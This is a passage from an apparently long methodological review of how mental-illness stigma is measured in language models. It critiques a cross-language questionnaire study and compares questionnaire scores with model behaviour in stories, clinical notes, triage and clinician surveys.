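Xu and Hu report 13 of the 14 language gaps as statistically significant, 12 of them at p < 0.001. Their tests appear to count every answer as a separate observation. The Mental Illness Stigma Scale has 28 items, so 100 runs produce 2,800 answers per language. With the published standard deviations of 0.89 and 0.83, GPT-4o's gap of 0.05 points gives

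t = 0.05 / √((0.89² + 0.83²) / 2,800) ≈ 2.2

which just passes the usual threshold of about 2 and matches the reported p < 0.05. With a sample size of 100, t would be only 0.4.

The 2,800 answers are not independent, because most of them are repeats. On the personal part of the Depression Stigma Scale in English, GPT-4o's answers have a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. A model that always answered "2" to three of the nine items and "1" to the other six would produce the same figures. If GPT-4o did this, all the variation is between items, and the second run adds no information. When Xu and Hu repeated the questionnaires at a temperature of 1, which makes the answers much more random, the standard deviations hardly changed. For GPT-4o on the Mental Illness Stigma Scale in English, the standard deviation went from 0.83 to 0.85.

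If the runs are effectively copies, the sample size is closer to the number of items. The same calculation with 28 instead of 2,800 gives t ≈ 0.2. Of the twelve gaps for the six scores whose number of items is known, only GPT-4o's on the self-stigma scale would then pass the threshold, with t ≈ 2.4. This is a rough check. A better test would pair each item with its translation, which could detect smaller gaps but needs the answers to each item.

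The effect sizes have a related problem. The standard deviation in Cohen's d here describes how much a model's answers vary from item to item, whereas in a survey it describes how much people differ. GPT-4o's gaps on self-stigma and perceived depression stigma are nearly equal in points, 0.53 and 0.52, but d is almost twice as large for self-stigma because the model's answers to those items varied less. A d of 1.09 therefore does not describe a gap between two populations.

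The gaps are still real differences in the output of these two models, given these translations, and no significance test is needed to show that 2.86 is higher than 2.33. Significance matters when researchers want to generalise to other items, wordings, translations or models, and they can't learn whether the gaps generalise by repeating one wording 100 times. Other wordings could change the results considerably. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' answers to a survey of cultural values changed when only the order of the options or the response format changed. Researchers could ask each stigma item in, say, 20 English wordings and 20 Chinese ones, and see whether the gap between languages is larger than the variation within each.

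The rerun at the higher temperature suggests that some gaps are fragile. GPT-4o's gap on the Devaluation-Discrimination Scale shrank from 0.20 to 0.07, and its gap on the Mental Illness Stigma Scale changed sign. The self-stigma and OMS-HC gaps stayed the same.

### Finding stigma in interviews

For the first practical task, Xu and Hu used interviews that Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *What is Stigma Attributed to?* A chatbot made small talk with each of 684 participants, told them a story about Avery, a character with depression, and then asked seven questions adapted from the Attribution Questionnaire. One question was whether the participant would be comfortable with someone like Avery as a tenant. The chatbot asked follow-up questions when answers were short.

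The result is 4,141 snippets, each covering one question. Two research assistants, guided by a mental health specialist, independently labelled each snippet as free of stigma or as showing one of seven types, such as anger, fear or social distance. They agreed on 87% of the snippets (κ = 0.71). In the final corpus, 54% of snippets are labelled free of stigma. The stigma is often mild. For example, one participant would rent to Avery but "might have to think more about it" before sharing a home, and this answer was labelled social distance.

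Xu and Hu translated the snippets with the commercial service DeepL, used GPT-4.1 to check that the translations preserved the meaning, and inspected a random sample by hand. Each model then labelled every snippet as stigmatising or not, 30 times per language, and Xu and Hu used the majority answer.

| Model | Language | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 0.737 | 0.943 | 0.466 |
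| GPT-4o | Chinese | 0.717 | 0.927 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3 | English | 0.769 | 0.930 | 0.547 |
| Qwen3 | Chinese | 0.722 | 0.927 | 0.441 |

Precision was about the same in both languages, but recall was lower in Chinese. Qwen3 caught 54 stigmatising snippets only in English and 13 only in Chinese, while GPT-4o caught 31 and 16. These tests are sounder than the questionnaire tests because the 30 runs are combined into one answer per snippet, so each unit is a different snippet.

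The drop for Qwen3 is large enough to matter to anyone using it to moderate Chinese text. But GPT-4o missed more than half of the stigmatising snippets in English, a bigger problem than the gap between its English and Chinese results. The instructions were very short, though, and when Meng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the annotators' full codebook, it reached 83.5% accuracy on the harder task of also naming the type of stigma.

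Both the instructions and the snippets changed language, so the result could reflect prompting in Chinese, translating the evidence, or both. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors often involved subtle phrasing, such as advice that someone "definitely" needs treatment, or a participant attributing a harsh view to the neighbours. Such cues are easy to lose in translation. The labels also come from people who read the English text, so a snippet that a model marks as harmless in Chinese may in fact be slightly more harmless than the original. Xu and Hu partly address this with a second translation from Google, which gave nearly the same gaps in recall, but two machine translators could soften the same phrases. To help separate the two effects, Chinese-speaking annotators could relabel the translations, and the models could judge English snippets under Chinese instructions.

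### Grading the severity of depression

In the second task, the models classified social media posts as showing minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. Accuracy was poor in both languages. Both models scored 45% in English, while in Chinese GPT-4o scored 43% and Qwen3 42%. Both underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated 43 posts in Chinese but not in English, and 11 in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. The difference was largest for moderate and severe cases, where missing a person's condition is most dangerous.

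On average, though, both models overestimated severity in both languages. With the levels numbered from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's mean error was +0.29 in English and +0.21 in Chinese. Chinese prompts reduced the models' average overestimation but made them more likely to miss serious cases.

Xu and Hu present the two tasks as signs that the shift in questionnaire scores extends to decisions. The task results match the questionnaire scores only loosely. GPT-4o had the wider language gap on five of the seven questionnaire scores, but Qwen3's recall fell far more in Chinese. Underestimating depression is also different from stigma, because a model that was more reluctant to choose the more serious label in Chinese would produce both task results with no change in its attitude to mental illness.

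### Attitudes in Chinese text

Xu and Hu favour the explanation that Chinese prompts draw on the attitudes expressed in Chinese writing, where mental illness carries more shame and loss of face. Surveys of people give this some support. Krendl and Pescosolido (2020), in *Countries and Cultural Differences in the Stigma of Mental Illness*, analysed interviews with about 11,000 adults in four Eastern and seven Western countries. Each respondent heard a vignette about depression or schizophrenia. On a scale from 1 to 4, desired social distance averaged 2.77 in the East and 2.41 in the West.

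The differences between China and the United States were less consistent. Chinese respondents wanted more social distance than Americans (2.75 against 2.53) and worried more about what would happen if others learned of the illness (2.29 against 1.88). But they thought the person less dangerous (2.50 against 2.73), and the two countries' scores on the other four measures of prejudice were within 0.06 of each other.

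On a range from 0 to 1, the national difference in social distance is 0.07. The difference between English and Chinese prompts on the vignettes is 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for Qwen3. This similarity is limited evidence that the models reflect national attitudes, because their vignette score combines social distance with expected violence, and the two countries differ in opposite directions on these measures. If the models had picked up Chinese attitudes in any detail, prompting in Chinese should raise their social distance and lower their expectation of violence. Reporting the two measures separately would test this.

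Western respondents wanted more distance from the person with schizophrenia than from the person with depression (d = 0.41), while Eastern respondents made almost no distinction (d = 0.04). If the cultural explanation is right, the difference between the two vignettes should also narrow when the prompt is in Chinese. The published model scores are averages over all four vignettes, including the one about daily troubles, so they cannot show whether it does.

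Language is also a poor stand-in for country, because Chinese text comes from Taiwan and Singapore as well as mainland China, and English text comes from many countries.

### Translation and the use of the response scale

Back-translation catches changes of meaning better than changes of strength. In the sample prompt that Xu and Hu print, "somewhat disagree" becomes a Chinese phrase closer to "disagree a little", and the adverb for "strongly" can also mean "fully". A model that firmly rejects a statement might therefore choose the end of the scale in English but the option next to it in Chinese. The English prompt also forbids "any thought process", while the Chinese one only rules out extra explanation. Xu and Hu used a second translator to check the practical tasks but not the questionnaires.

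GPT-4o's largest language gap, 13% of the range, is similar in size to gaps found with scales unrelated to stigma. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' scores differed by 5–20% between translated versions of the same item.

The models may also use the rating scales differently in the two languages. Six of GPT-4o's seven English scores are below the midpoint of their range, and all six are closer to it in Chinese, so a model that gave more neutral answers in Chinese would appear more stigmatising. But a uniform pull toward the middle would move every score the same fraction of the way to the midpoint, and GPT-4o's scores moved anywhere from 10% of the way for personal depression stigma to 79% for the vignettes and self-stigma. Such a pull also doesn't explain Qwen3's score on the Mental Illness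 Stigma Scale, which was above the midpoint in English and moved further from it in Chinese.

Neutral answers seem a likelier explanation for the self-stigma score, where GPT-4o's gap is largest, than for any other score. A language model doesn't see a therapist or have self-esteem, so the neutral answer, "3", is arguably the most sensible reply to every item. GPT-4o's Chinese average of 2.86 is close to that.

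A tendency to agree with any statement is easier to rule out for this scale. Half of its items are reverse-scored, as *Preliminary Evidence of Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Benefit* notes, so extra agreement raises the score on five items and lowers it on the other five. The tendency is harder to rule out for the Depression Stigma Scale, where agreement with any item counts as stigma. This kind of bias can account for most of the variation in models' answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. On the personality inventory, a preference for one end of the scale, regardless of the item, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

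Their method could be applied to each language in turn. If F is the mean raw answer to the stigmatising items, R the mean raw answer to the favourable ones and m the midpoint, then

stigma = m + (F − R) / 2

agreement bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a five-point scale, a respondent with F = 2 and R = 4 has a stigma score of 2 and no bias. A respondent with F = 3 and R = 5 has the same stigma score and a bias of 1. On a scale made up only of stigmatising items, the second respondent would seem to hold more stigma than the first.

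None of these explanations fits Qwen3's lack of a gap between English and Chinese on the Devaluation-Discrimination Scale especially well. Its standard deviation of 0.46 is about the smallest possible with a mean of 3.30, so nearly all its scored answers must have been 3 or 4 out of 7 in both languages. The equal scores may only mean that Qwen3 gave answers near the middle of the scale in both languages.

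### What a test of measurement invariance would need

Comparing the two languages requires evidence that the scales work in the same way in both. In the usual statistical model, respondent i's answer to item j is

x = τ_j + λ_j × stigma_i + error

where λ_j is how strongly the item reflects stigma and τ_j is the item's baseline. If λ_j is equal in both languages, the expected gap on an item is

(τ_j in Chinese − τ_j in English) + λ_j × (stigma in Chinese − stigma in English)

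A harsher translation changes the first term and a harsher attitude changes the second. The means alone cannot show which one moved.

Estimating these quantities takes many different respondents. Two models, each run 100 times, count as only two respondents. Researchers could use many models as the sample, as in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), where 50 models answered 45 questionnaires. Fifty is still few for a 28-item scale with seven subscales, and models from the same developer are not independent. The shorter self-stigma scale would be a more realistic start.

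*Cross-Cultural Measurement Invariance of Scales Assessing Stigma* cites evidence from people supporting the equivalence of the Self-Stigma of Seeking Help Scale across groups from Taiwan, the United States and four other countries. That evidence does not cover the new translations given to the models, or show that the items work in models as they do in people.

Using existing Chinese versions would at least make it easier to compare models with people. The Devaluation-Discrimination Scale has a Chinese version with tested reliability and validity. *The relationship between public stigma, self-stigma, and non-suicidal self-injury in outpatient adolescents* describes it as having four response options, whereas the models chose from seven. Researchers could also give the exact English and Chinese items to bilingual people, in random order and some weeks apart. If they consistently answer an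 item more harshly in Chinese, the translation is probably flawed, although bilinguals may also express somewhat different attitudes in each language.

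## Questionnaire answers compared with stories and health advice

The models' results on Xu and Hu's two practical tasks matched their questionnaire scores only loosely, and in both tasks the models judged what someone else had written. Chatbots also write stories, answer health questions and help clinicians with medical records. If stigma scores have criterion validity in language models, a low score should predict fair treatment of people with psychiatric conditions in this kind of work.

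Researchers can test that prediction by checking whether models with lower stigma scores behave better, or whether the diagnoses that draw the harshest questionnaire answers also draw the worst treatment. Finding that models look tolerant on a questionnaire and biased elsewhere is not enough, because a questionnaire that makes every model look too tolerant could still identify the worst one.

### The precedent in research on implicit bias

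People who endorse equality on a questionnaire can still show bias on less direct tests. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to eight chat models by replacing reaction times with choices.

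In their word test, a model receives two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a list of words about work or home, and puts one of the names beside each word. The score is

bias = (share of Ben's words that concern work) + (share of Julia's words that concern home) − 1

A score of 0 means the names made no difference, and 1 means the model sorted every word according to the stereotype. If seven of Ben's eight words concern work and seven of Julia's eight concern home, the score is 0.75.

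In a second test, models made decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend candidates with white-sounding names as supervisors and candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work. Bai and colleagues covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found widespread bias in models that looked unbiased on standard tests. Scores on the word test predicted the decisions better than a measure based on word embeddings did, which is evidence of the word test's criterion validity.

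The researchers had the models choose between people because psychologists have found that relative judgements reveal implicit bias better than separate ratings do. The stigma scales ask about one person or group at a time, so a model could accept a colleague with schizophrenia in one conversation and a colleague with daily troubles in another, yet always pick the colleague with daily troubles when it had to choose. But a model given only two names and a list of words may treat a forced choice as a request for the conventional pairing.

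### Stories in which only the diagnosis changes

Xi Wang, Yujia Zhou and Guangyu Zhou made a similar comparison for health conditions in a 2026 *Nature Health* study. Bucci (2026) described the study in *Lo stigma sociale di certe diagnosi e l'incognita IA*, written for the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*. The researchers gave six language models standard stigma scales and compared the answers with a benchmark from 56,612 people. They also gave the models 51 everyday situations to complete or judge, changing only the character's health condition. The conditions included mental disorders, HIV, hepatitis B, back pain and high blood pressure, with a healthy character as the control.

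The models showed less stigma than the human benchmark on the scales, but in the situations they treated characters with mental disorders, HIV or hepatitis B systematically differently from the healthy character. Bucci reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and groups the psychiatric conditions together.

The researchers collected 61,200 decisions, or 200 per model for each situation if divided evenly. The large total makes the averages for these situations precise but, as with repeated runs of a questionnaire, how well the result generalises depends more on the 51 texts than on the number of decisions.

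Bucci concludes that models look fairer than people when they answer direct questions but show more prejudice when a diagnosis appears in a concrete situation. The two results have different baselines, however:

scale result = model's stigma score − people's stigma score

story result = unfavourable judgements of the ill character − unfavourable judgements of the healthy character

Suppose people score 0.40 on a stigma scale from 0 to 1 and a model scores 0.20. Suppose also that, in the stories, people judge the character with HIV unfavourably 15 percentage points more often than the healthy one, while the model's gap is 6 points. Both published findings would hold, but the model would show less stigma than people on both tests. The questionnaire would have correctly predicted the result in the stories. Bucci's account compares models with people only on the scales. Giving the same 51 situations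 to people would show whether the models' apparent advantage disappears.

A low questionnaire score does not guarantee equal treatment, because all six models scored low and still made unequal judgements. The findings are less informative about whether the questionnaire can rank models, because with only six models, a correlation between scale scores and story bias would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

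It is also unclear whose attitude a story expresses. If a model continues a story by having the neighbours avoid a woman with HIV, it may be predicting how neighbours behave, which is closer to perceived stigma than to personal stigma. Novelists write such scenes without approving of them. This objection is weaker when the model itself has to make a choice or recommendation, as Bucci says it did in some of the situations.

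The kind of unfavourable judgement also depended on the condition. The models linked HIV and psychiatric conditions more often to danger or social distance, and back pain and high blood pressure more often to pity or reduced competence. A scale that measures only fear and social distance would miss pity and judgements of reduced competence. Bucci points out that patients lose autonomy when others present them as less capable, even if nobody rejects them.

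Bucci attributes the contrast between the two tests to safety training, which can teach a model to avoid openly stigmatising statements more easily than it can remove associations learned from text. But direct questions can also produce stigmatising answers. *Auditing LLM Responses to Harmful Stereotypes Targeting Mental Health Groups* (2026) reports that several widely used open-weight models endorsed harmful stereotypes when prompted to justify them, and that common tools for detecting harmful content often missed these answers. The models may have endorsed the stereotypes partly because they were following instructions, but the results still show that a model can give a user text that it would reject as a questionnaire item.

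### Terminology in answers about alcohol and drugs

The second kind of evidence comes from models' answers to ordinary health questions. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a 2025 study in the *Journal of Addiction Medicine*. Researchers gave 14 models 60 clinically relevant prompts about alcohol use disorder, alcohol-associated liver disease and substance use disorder. Physicians checked the answers against the wording rules of two US agencies, the National Institute on Drug Abuse and its counterpart for alcohol, the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism.

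These guidelines discourage certain terms and suggest replacements. These are some of the examples that Mass General Brigham gives:

| Term | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Addict | Defines the person by the condition | Person with substance use disorder |
| Alcoholism | Outdated and not clinical | Alcohol use disorder |
| Habit | Trivialises a medical disorder | Alcohol use disorder, unhealthy use |
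| Clean / dirty | Implies moral purity | Testing negative / positive |
| Addicted baby | Labels and blames the infant | Newborn with neonatal withdrawal syndrome |

Without special instructions, 35.4% of answers contained stigmatising language. With instructions designed to prevent it, 6.3% did. Mass General Brigham describes this as an 88% reduction in likelihood, but the share of answers fell by 82%:

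1 − 6.3 / 35.4 ≈ 82%

The higher figure matches the reduction in odds, meaning the number of answers with such language divided by the number without it:

1 − (6.3 / 93.7) / (35.4 / 64.6) ≈ 88%

The improvement is large on either measure and required only a change of prompt, which makes it useful to hospitals that cannot retrain a model.

An attitude scale measures how strongly a respondent agrees with a statement, such as that most people with a condition are dangerous. A terminology standard applies only to the choice of words, so a sentence can break it and still express acceptance, as in "Many alcoholics recover and make excellent colleagues." "I would never work with a person with alcohol use disorder" uses the recommended term but expresses rejection.

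The guidelines exist because wording affects readers. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites evidence that "substance abuser" provokes more negative attitudes among health care providers than "substance use disorder" and makes appropriate treatment less likely. Patients in the United States can also read their own notes online. A model's word choice can therefore do harm whether or not it reflects anything like an attitude.

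Word lists date quickly, and the names of both institutes contain terms that their own guidelines discourage. A program that only matched strings would also penalise a helpful referral to Alcoholics Anonymous, because the name contains a discouraged word. Having physicians read the answers reduces this problem, but the results then depend on their judgement as well as on the list.

Answer length also affects the result. Longer answers were more likely to contain stigmatising language, as one would expect when a single term is enough to fail an answer. But in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, which evaluated answers about sexually transmitted infections, ratings of destigmatising language rose with word count (ρ = 0.41). The study suggests that normalising a condition and avoiding blame takes extra words. A long answer can therefore score worse when checked for forbidden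 terms but better when rated on its overall message.

A much larger study, Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), counted stigmatising terms in models' reasoning about clinical records. It covered 107 models on 35 tasks, or 3,745 combinations of model and task. An automated detector found stigmatising terms in 84% of the combinations, but the average rates were low, at 1.97% for open-source models and 1.60% for proprietary ones. The 84% figure is much higher because it includes every combination in which a term appeared even once.

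This study is also one of the few to compare stigmatising language with task performance, and it found a correlation of −0.304 between the rate of stigmatising terms and accuracy. Yesil Science takes this to mean that biased language makes clinical reasoning worse, but the correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and weaker models may both use more stigmatising terms and make more errors. Prompting reduced stigmatising terms by up to 92% without harming clinical performance, which fits either explanation but suggests that accuracy does not depend on such terms.

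The substance use study offers only indirect evidence about the questionnaires, since it examined wording rather than agreement with stigmatising beliefs. Its result on prompting contrasts with the vignette experiment, in which Moore and colleagues also warned their models against stigma but gpt-4o still gave stigmatising answers about alcohol dependence 43% of the time. The models and prompts were different, but it seems easier to change a model's vocabulary than its stated willingness to work with someone. A developer who removed stigmatising wording could not assume that the model's other answers had improved.

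### Stigmatising sentences in a patient's notes

While the models in the substance use study produced stigmatising words themselves, *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such words in somebody else's notes. It comes closest to a direct test of criterion validity because it measured attitudes and treatment decisions in the same nine models, but it covers only physical illnesses: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia.

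They wrote a neutral note about a patient with each illness and then inserted up to 21 stigmatising phrases of three kinds. Some cast doubt on the patient ("is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'"), some assigned blame, and some maligned the patient with derogatory descriptions. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. The model then chose one of four treatment plans, scored 0 for the least responsive, 50 for either of two intermediate plans and 100 for the most comprehensive. The effect is

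change = mean score with stigmatising language − mean score with the neutral note

Suppose half the answers to a neutral note score 100 and half score 50, so the mean is 75. If stigmatising language moves every answer to an intermediate plan, the mean falls to 50, a change of −25.

All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shifted toward less intensive treatment. A single sentence produced a significant shift, and more sentences produced a larger one. These effects were much larger than those of the patient's age, gender or race.

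The models also completed a ten-item scale of clinicians' attitudes, originally developed for sickle cell disease. It asks how much the clinician likes and respects the patient, whether they could be friends, and whether the patient is likely to exaggerate pain or ignore medical advice. Attitude scores fell in every model and for every illness, but the decisions varied much more. The orderings did not match either:

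| Comparison | Largest change in treatment | Largest change in attitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | Qwen and DeepSeek | Gemini |
| Between illnesses | Fibromyalgia | Sickle cell disease |
| Between kinds of language | Doubt | Blame |

GLM's treatment decisions changed least, but Claude's attitude scores fell least, so a hospital that chose a model by its attitude score might not get the one with the steadiest decisions. For sickle cell disease, Huang and colleagues suggest that standard pain treatment protocols may keep decisions steady even when the attitude score falls sharply.

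Part of the fall in attitude scores comes from inferences that the notes support. A note that calls a patient noncompliant is evidence that the patient will ignore advice, and that prediction is one of the ten items. Some of the paired phrases also differ in meaning as well as tone. "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" describes a different pattern from "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", and a careful doctor might prescribe differently after reading it. The effect of wording that expresses doubt, such as "insists", is harder to excuse because it adds no clinical fact. The scoring also treats more intensive care as better, which is reasonable for undertreated pain but less clearly so for a plan that combines a scan with a referral for knee surgery.

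Letting the model reason more reduced the bias in its treatment decisions but did not eliminate it. Asking it to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding helped less, and neither method substantially improved the attitude scores. Huang and colleagues tested these methods only on the model with the most biased decisions for each illness, but the weak results suggest that prompting a model to use neutral language may not keep the wording of its input from influencing it.

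### A psychiatric history in the emergency department

An experiment on triage, the ordering of emergency patients by urgency, adds psychiatric history and actual medical outcomes. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes this experiment by Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues. Using records from two US academic hospitals, they paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked several models which patient to prioritise. With neutral summaries, the models did much better than chance at picking the patient who would get worse.

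The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary. A history of psychiatric emergencies led the model to switch its choice away from the patient in up to 9.5% of comparisons, and a label for frequent emergency visits had the same effect in up to 9.4%. These are the highest rates found, and results varied greatly between models. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

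Any added text might change a few close decisions, so the researchers also compared neutral and stigmatising versions of the same information. The stigmatising wording did more damage in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This supports Huang and colleagues' result with real records and a clearer standard of harm, because it is a mistake to lower the priority of a patient who is about to deteriorate, whatever one thinks of intensive treatment.

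Stigma questionnaires need a criterion to be tested against, and this experiment provides one. A researcher could give the same models the OMS-HC or the social distance items and check whether the scores predict how often a psychiatric history changes the triage decision. Alexander describes no such comparison, so the result shows that models can disadvantage psychiatric patients, but not whether a questionnaire would have identified which models do.

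### Whether the same conditions fare worst

In the survey vignettes, language models showed clearly more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression. The other methods can confirm only parts of this ranking because each compared different conditions.

| Method | Comparison | Fares worse |
|---|---|---|
| Survey vignettes (Moore and colleagues) | Three disorders and daily troubles | Schizophrenia and alcohol dependence |
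| Stories (Bucci) | Mental and physical conditions and a healthy control | Psychiatric conditions and HIV, for danger or distance |
| Health answers (Mass General Brigham) | Alcohol and substance use only | No comparison with other disorders |
| Clinical notes (Huang and colleagues) | Four physical illnesses | Fibromyalgia for treatment, sickle cell disease for attitude |
| Triage (Alexander) | Added details in a patient's record | Psychiatric history and frequent visits |

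Danger appears in both the stories and the vignettes. In the vignette experiment, llama3.1-405b almost always predicted violence from the character with schizophrenia, and the models in the *Nature Health* study associated psychiatric conditions with danger or distance. These results lend some support to the questionnaire items on violence and social distance. They don't support the gap between schizophrenia and depression, because a difference between psychiatric conditions as a group and a healthy control could come from either condition.

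The high rate of stigmatising terms for alcohol and drug problems does not necessarily confirm the harsh vignette answers about alcohol dependence. Everyday English has many more disparaging nouns for people who drink or use drugs than for people with depression, so a word list for depression would be shorter. Even if the 14 models had also answered questions about depression, a lower rate could have reflected the shorter list.

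Of the four illnesses in the clinical notes, cirrhosis is the most closely associated with alcohol, but it ranked third for the change in treatment, behind fibromyalgia and obesity. This does not contradict the vignette results either, because Huang and colleagues compared notes on the same illness with and without stigmatising language. Any stigma that the word "cirrhosis" carries was present in both versions and cancelled out, so a model that treated every patient with cirrhosis equally badly would have shown no change.

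## Comparing models with clinicians

A chatbot that counsels people or helps a doctor does part of a clinician's job, so clinicians are a more relevant comparison than the general public. Researchers have surveyed thousands of clinicians about stigma, but have rarely asked clinicians and models the same questions.

### Clinicians' scores on the OMS-HC

Torres, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of stigma towards mental illness among Portuguese healthcare professionals*, gave a 12-item version of the OMS-HC to 292 professionals. Totals can run from 12 to 60, and the average was 22.17, which they call low to moderate. Other versions have more items, so comparing them requires an average per item:

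22.17 / 12 ≈ 1.85

The table shows this figure beside the scores Xu and Hu obtained from GPT-4o. Each item is scored from 1 to 5, and a higher score means more stigma.

| Respondents | Items | Mean per item |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese mental health professionals | 12 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o, in English | 15 | 1.75 |
| All Portuguese professionals surveyed | 12 | 1.85 |
| Portuguese general practitioners | 12 | 2.00 |
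| Other Portuguese health professionals | 12 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o, in Chinese | 15 | 2.20 |
| Mental health professionals in Kazakhstan | 15 | 2.67 |

The Kazakh figure comes from *Stigmatizing attitudes toward mental illness among mental health professionals in Kazakhstan* (Abdusalyamova, Nurkatov and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 348 people, including psychiatrists, addiction specialists and nurses. Those who worked in addiction care scored about two points higher than their colleagues on the 75-point scale. Half the sample came from one region and the survey link spread through messaging groups, so part of the difference from Portugal may come from who chose to answer.

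Scores also vary within Europe, so there is no single clinician norm even for one profession on one scale. Ori, Szocsics and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-cultural analysis of the stigmatising attitudes of psychiatrists across Europe*, surveyed 4,245 psychiatrists in 32 countries and found scores below half the maximum, or 2.5 per item. *The relationship between mental-health-related stigma among psychiatrists and country indicators across Europe* reports lower scores in countries with a higher Human Development Index (r = −0.50). In Hungary, psychiatrists who saw stigmatising attitudes in their close colleagues scored higher themselves, according to *Stigma towards mental illness and help-seeking behaviors among adult and child psychiatrists*.

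The Portuguese norm has a further problem. When Moreira and colleagues validated the same 12 items on an earlier sample, the average was 39.12, or 3.26 per item. Attitudes can hardly have changed that much within a year. The likeliest explanation is that one of the two teams scored some items backwards. Each subscale has four items, so reversing a subscale score means subtracting it from 24:

disclosure and help-seeking: 24 − 15.37 = 8.63 (Torres and colleagues: 8.43)

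social distance: 24 − 16.81 = 7.19 (Torres and colleagues: 7.18)

The match is too close to be a coincidence. The lower total is more believable because it fits the European results, but we would need the averages for individual items to be sure. If the higher total were correct, GPT-4o would look far more tolerant than Portuguese professionals in both languages.

### How far the comparison can go

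If the lower total is correct, the professionals' standard deviation was 5.41 points, or 0.45 per item. If their scores are also roughly normally distributed, GPT-4o would be at about the 41st percentile of the Portuguese sample when it answers in English and the 78th when it answers in Chinese. These percentiles are valid only if the two scales are interchangeable.

The Portuguese version leaves out three of the 15 items: "If I had a mental illness, I would tell my friends", an item about having negative reactions despite one's professional beliefs, and "There is little I can do to help people with mental illness". GPT-4o's English average of 1.75 gives a total of 26.25. If it scored 1 on each of the three omitted items, its average on the other 12 would be (26.25 − 3) / 12 ≈ 1.94, close to the general practitioners' average. If it scored a neutral 3 on each, the average would be (26.25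 − 9) / 12 ≈ 1.44, well below the mental health professionals' average.

Even two 12-item versions can differ. The Italian one, described in *Mental Health Nurses' Perceived Appropriateness of Coercive Measures and Security Technologies*, has two subscales instead of three, keeps the item about being able to do little to help, and numbers its answers from 0 to 4. A total of 22 on that version averages 1.83 per item, equivalent to 2.83 on the Portuguese numbering, which starts at 1.

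Language is another obstacle. Ori and colleagues tested measurement invariance and concluded that psychiatrists' scores can be compared across European countries, but their result does not cover Xu and Hu's Chinese translation or language models.

The most serious difficulty is that the total score separates clinicians mainly by what they would do if they became ill, and a language model cannot become ill. In the Portuguese survey, mental health professionals scored 3.6 points lower than general practitioners, and 2.4 of those points came from the subscale on disclosing and seeking help for one's own illness. The two groups were almost equal on attitudes toward patients, at 6.37 and 6.42. GPT-4o's English score falls in the range of Portuguese professionals, which is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that GPT-4o is less prejudiced than a general practitioner.

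### What clinicians think of schizophrenia

The OMS-HC measures attitudes toward mental illness in general, so its scores cannot show whether clinicians distinguish between diagnoses as models do. Kruse and Dodell-Feder's review of schizophrenia stigma is more informative. The 44 studies they reviewed used 41 different measures, 26 of them only once, so they compared the directions of differences and did not report a pooled average.

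Generalists mostly showed more stigma than mental health specialists, and medical students often showed the most. Psychologists tended to show the least. Results for psychiatrists conflict. In a Portuguese study, psychiatrists felt less fear and anger than other doctors. In a Russian one, 20 psychiatrists wanted about as much social distance from patients as 121 other health workers did. More than half the psychiatrists surveyed about schizophrenia at a Brazilian congress had high stigma scores. Canadian psychiatrists and trainees wanted more distance from a person with schizophrenia than from one with diabetes, even though the vignette described the psychotic symptoms as well controlled.

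Clinicians also judge schizophrenia more harshly than depression. In a survey, 306 American psychologists rated a person with schizophrenia as less effective, less understandable and less like themselves than a person with depression. Sixty-nine percent considered the person with schizophrenia highly dissimilar to themselves, while 4% said the same of an ordinary member of the public. Australian general practitioners, psychiatrists and psychologists all expected people with schizophrenia to face more discrimination than people with depression.

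Health workers can hold even harsher attitudes toward alcohol problems. Nurses in Belgium, France and Canada stigmatised severe alcohol use disorder more than schizophrenia, and the Russian health workers wanted the most distance from people with drug or alcohol problems and the least from people with depression or epilepsy. Models showed a similar pattern in the vignette experiments, and a model that imitated clinicians perfectly would still treat the diagnoses unequally.

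### Forecasts of recovery

A few researchers have given models and clinicians the same vignette, but asked mainly about recovery. Elyoseph and Levkovich (2024), in *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts*, tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in August 2023. The vignette describes a 24-year-old who has withdrawn to a bedroom, shouts as if someone else were there and feels spied on by a neighbour. Each model answered ten times about a woman and ten times about a man. Elyoseph and Levkovich compared the answers with an Australian survey, published in 2001, of about 1,500 professionals and 982 members of the public.

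The table gives the forecasts, in percent, for a person who receives appropriate treatment. It omits the two worst of the six possible answers, which almost nobody chose. The last column gives the average of all answers on a scale from 1 (full recovery with no further problems) to 6 (getting worse).

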